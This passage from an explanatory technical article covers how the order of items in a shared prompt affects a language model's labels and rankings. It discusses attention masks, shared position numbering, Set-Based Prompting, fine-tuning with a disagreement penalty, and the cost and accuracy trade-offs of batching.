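The mask isn't enough without the new position numbers. With 1,500 tokens of instructions and items of 100 tokens, the twelfth item would normally start at position 2,601. Even with the other items masked, it would be 1,100 positions further from the instructions than the first item, and rotary encoding would change its attention scores. With shared numbering, every item starts at position 1,501 and every label at 1,601. Xie and Alanwar point out that an item's key mustn't depend on its slot either. If the twelfth item's text begins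 with "12:", its label can still reflect that number.

In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested the mask and the numbering separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score 25 films for a user from the user's last 20 ratings. Each film's score came from the probabilities of the tokens in its own description, so no text followed the list. They then shuffled the films and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

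| Version of the model | Agreement between orders (τ) | Ranking quality (nDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention and positions | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| Shared positions only | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| Mask only | 0.919 | 0.730 |
| Mask and shared positions | 0.988 | 0.726 |

Using shared positions without the mask made the model much worse, probably because each film's tokens could then attend to many others with the same position number. With both changes, agreement would be exactly 1 if arithmetic were exact. Rounding errors that swap films with nearly equal scores may explain the remaining disagreement.

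Glavas and colleagues compared isolated answers with answers from separate prompts for six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice tests, where each answer is one token long and so resembles a label, 99.1 to 100 percent of answers were identical. With longer answers, 91.3 to 98.1 percent matched exactly. They attribute the differences to rounding, which has more chances to change a longer answer.

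Since isolation gives essentially the same labels as separate prompts, its advantage is speed. A cache avoids processing the instructions again, but the graphics processor still has to read the stored data once per request for every token it generates. In a shared prompt, one read can serve many items. Zhao and Flanigan added the method to SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and compared it with ordinary caching. On 2,086 multiple-choice questions about 115 articles, it cut the time from 133 seconds to 74, while accuracy went from 76.1 percent to 75.9.

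The gain may be smaller for labelling. It was largest when 64 or more questions shared a document of at least 8,000 tokens, and it disappeared with 16 questions about a 512-token document. Glavas and colleagues likewise found that their method never beat caching when each document had one question, but beat it in 73 percent of comparisons when each had 16 or 32. A user with 1,500 tokens of instructions would have to measure the difference.

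### Labels written after the whole list

Isolating the items' texts from one another doesn't isolate the labels if the model writes them as an ordinary list at the end. Text after the items has no item tag, so each label could still depend on every item and on the labels before it, even though the items' representations wouldn't influence one another.

In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) designed Set-Based Prompting to work this way for multiple-choice questions. The answer options can't draw on one another and all start at the same position, while the text after them can draw on every option. The mask and positions then carry no information about the options' order, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that reordering the options can't change the output.

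The method suits multiple-choice questions because the model has to compare the options. In batched labelling, it would remove the effect of order, but a comment's label could still change if the other comments in the batch changed. The guarantee also requires each item to keep the same key when the order changes. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put numbers back on the options, accuracy improved but the guarantee no longer held, because the numbers reveal an order.

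Repeatable labels aren't necessarily separable. Sorting each batch alphabetically would also stop its labels from depending on the order of the original file, but they would still come from one arbitrary order. Dividing the items into different batches would give each item different neighbours in a different sequence, which could change its label.

Changing the attention of a finished model can lower its accuracy, because the model wasn't trained on such input. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested such a change on models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On commonsense questions, accuracy stayed within the range between the normal and reversed orders for every model except the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models did about as well as they did with a typical order of the options, or better, while Llama 3 did only as well as it did with its worst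 order.

Fine-tuning can recover the loss. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions in the order-free format. The usual training objective, which raises the probability of the right answer, made accuracy worse. A different loss worked:

max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is the same average for the most probable wrong answer, and m is the margin the model should keep between p and n. After this training, accuracy on two sets of questions the models hadn't seen rose above the share that the original models got right in at least one of two orders. The original models had no fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't show whether training and testing in the ordinary format would have worked better.

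Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to batches. Frohmann and colleagues adapted PINE, another method that removes order, to grade 20 passages in one prompt with Qwen3-4B. Ranking quality fell by 0.122, and the rankings became less stable. The model did as well as before when it graded one passage at a time, so the problem came from the changed attention between passages. Anyone who retrofits a mask should check both accuracy and stability before relying on the theory.

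### Training a model to ignore order

Changes to the prompt alone have not solved the problem. Prompt hints failed in the study of majority labels, and the prompt that Frohmann and colleagues used already told the model to evaluate every document independently. When they corrected the model's scores for a general preference for certain positions, the sets of passages kept by a threshold overlapped by 0.427 between shuffles, compared with 0.439 without the correction. Changing the placeholder grade in the ready-made answer to 1 made rankings very slightly more stable but less accurate, and changing it to 2 or 3 made them less stable and less accurate.

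They therefore trained the model to be consistent. For each of about 30,000 search queries, the untrained model first graded the candidate passages, and these grades became the training targets. The new model then scored each group of 20 passages in N random orders. Let sᵢ(d) be the score of passage d in order i, s̄(d) its average over the N orders, and y(d) its target. The loss is

mean over d of (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ × mean over i and d of (sᵢ(d) − s̄(d))²

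The first part keeps the scores close to the targets. Without it, the model could reduce the second part to zero by giving every passage the same score. The second part penalises differences between a passage's scores in different orders, and λ sets its weight. For search passages, Frohmann and colleagues used two orders and a λ of 5. Suppose a passage with a target of 2 scores 2 in the first order and 1 in the second. The first part is then zero. The average score is 1.5 and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the penalty is 5 × 0.5², or 1.25.

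They compared this method with four others, all based on Qwen3-4B. The table's first two columns are averages over 18 collections of search queries. The other two show how often reordering changed a second model's answers and how often it changed which pairs of responses were chosen for training another model.

| Training | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | Overlap of kept sets | Answers changed | Response pairs changed |
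|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.439 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Targets from one order | 0.449 | 0.656 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Targets averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.743 | 14.9% | 72.4% |
| Shuffled orders, weighted by position | 0.454 | 0.759 | 16.4% | 71.8% |
| Shuffled orders, same targets | 0.455 | 0.760 | 16.2% | 70.7% |
| Penalty for disagreement | 0.459 | 0.835 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

The overlaps of the five trained models differ widely, although their ranking quality differs by only 0.010. The ranking measure depends only on the order of the first ten passages, so a small score change can move a passage across a threshold without affecting the measure.

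If each shuffle keeps 20 of 100 passages, as in the earlier example, overlaps of 0.439 and 0.835 correspond to flip rates of about 16 and 4 percent. One pass of the model trained with the penalty was more stable than the average of ten passes of the untrained model (an overlap of 0.835 versus 0.707). Averaging ten passes of the trained model raised its overlap to 0.950.

Frohmann and colleagues measured how much order moved the scores relative to their overall spread. This ratio was 0.33 after training on targets from one order and 0.15 with the penalty, so the improvement doesn't come from squeezing all the scores together. They repeated the training on 12 models from three families, and the penalty gave more stable rankings than averaged targets for every one.

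Training on reordered groups also made the model less sensitive to which passages were in the group. When the researchers replaced one of the 100 candidates, the ten highest-ranked passages changed for 36 percent of queries, compared with 65 percent for the model trained on one order. But this training didn't make the model consistent when the passages' keys were renamed, and that required a separate penalty. A trained model still scored passages differently in a batch than alone, even after averaging over ten orders.

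The method therefore makes batches agree much better, but it doesn't make labels separable. Its remaining instability is well above the noise, since repeating the same order with the requests grouped differently on the server gave an overlap of 0.985. In all these results, the researchers read off the scores in a single pass. The penalty might work less well when a model writes a list of labels, because each label can then affect the next.

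### When neighbours help

Isolating candidates from each other removes useful information along with the unwanted influence. Frohmann and colleagues measured this tradeoff by running the same trained models with one candidate per prompt and with several. The table shows ranking quality with several candidates per prompt, and how much higher or lower it is than with one.

| Task | Candidates per prompt | Quality together | Change from alone |
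|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search passages | 20 | 0.459 | 0.000 |
| Finding passages that support an answer | 10 | 0.961 | +0.043 |
| Responses to maths problems (PPE-MATH) | 4 | 0.807 | +0.096 |
| Responses to knowledge questions (PPE MMLU-Pro) | 4 | 0.675 | +0.074 |
| General response quality (RewardBench-2) | 4 | 0.690 | +0.020 |
| General response preference (Nectar) | 4 | 0.617 | +0.006 |
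| Deliberately tricky comparisons (RM-Bench) | 4 | 0.715 | −0.040 |

The benefit was largest for maths, possibly because comparing several solutions to the same problem can expose a mistake that is hard to see in one of them. A separate model trained to score one response at a time reached only 0.719 on this task, so using a model in an unfamiliar format doesn't fully explain the advantage of the shared prompt.

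In the second task, each question needs facts from two of its ten passages, and one can make the other look relevant, as in the sea otter example. To test whether this explained the gain, Frohmann and colleagues replaced the nine neighbours with unrelated text of the same length. The real neighbours accounted for a gain of 0.048, the extra length for a gain of 0.003, and the longer answer template for a loss of 0.008.

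For search passages, sharing a prompt made no measurable difference in a single pass. A model trained to grade one passage at a time scored 0.466, and the model that graded 20 together scored 0.459. Averaging over ten orders gave a gain of 0.020, but the shared prompt's main advantage was that it cut waiting time per query by about 45 percent. In recommendations, Bito and colleagues found that isolating items lowered nDCG@10 by 0.02 to 0.05 across two models and two datasets, and they acknowledge that isolation may discard useful comparisons.

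These tasks all involve choosing among candidates for the same question, which often requires comparing them. Items in a labelling batch usually don't share a question in this way. For example, a comment about a referee doesn't help determine whether an unrelated comment is abusive. Neighbouring items may still help a model distinguish between categories, which is perhaps why topic labels for tweets became more accurate in larger batches.

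A user can provide that kind of help and keep the labels separable by putting the same reference items in the instructions for every prompt. Ten reference comments of 100 tokens each would add 1,000 tokens to the instructions and, with c = 0.1, raise the cost per item from 250 tokens to 350. The choice and order of the reference comments would affect the labels, but they would be the same for every item. The user could test whether the reference comments improve accuracy by comparing the model's labels with human labels for a sample.

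Another option is to use shared prompts only to prepare training data. Frohmann and colleagues trained two models to grade one passage at a time, one on targets from single-passage prompts and the other on targets from prompts of 20 passages. The second model's ranking quality was 0.029 higher. Its grades can't depend on neighbouring passages because it sees only one passage at a time, although its training targets did. The approach was less reliable for questions that need several passages. It recovered most of the benefit on one of three collections, part on another and none on the third.

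### Access to the model

Anyone who can send requests to a model can label one item per prompt, and many commercial services offer caching. Masks require control over the software that runs the model, which in practice means using an open-weight model on one's own hardware or a rented server. Zhao and Flanigan added only about 80 lines to SGLang's existing files, plus a small new package, but their version runs on a single GPU and supports only greedy decoding. The implementation by Glavas and colleagues uses a standard research library and doesn't change the model's code.

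Adding the penalty requires control over the training loss, which commercial fine-tuning services usually don't offer. Their customers could still train on shuffled batches in which each item keeps the same target label. In the passage experiment, a similar method raised the overlap from 0.656 to 0.760, a little over half the improvement from the penalty. The effect might differ for labels that the model writes as text.

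Frohmann and colleagues used about 90 hours of GPU time to train the main model, not counting the work of producing the targets. That could be worthwhile for a platform that labels comments continuously. For a single dataset of 100,000 short items, cached single-item prompts need no training and would cost only $45 more than batches of 25 in the example above.
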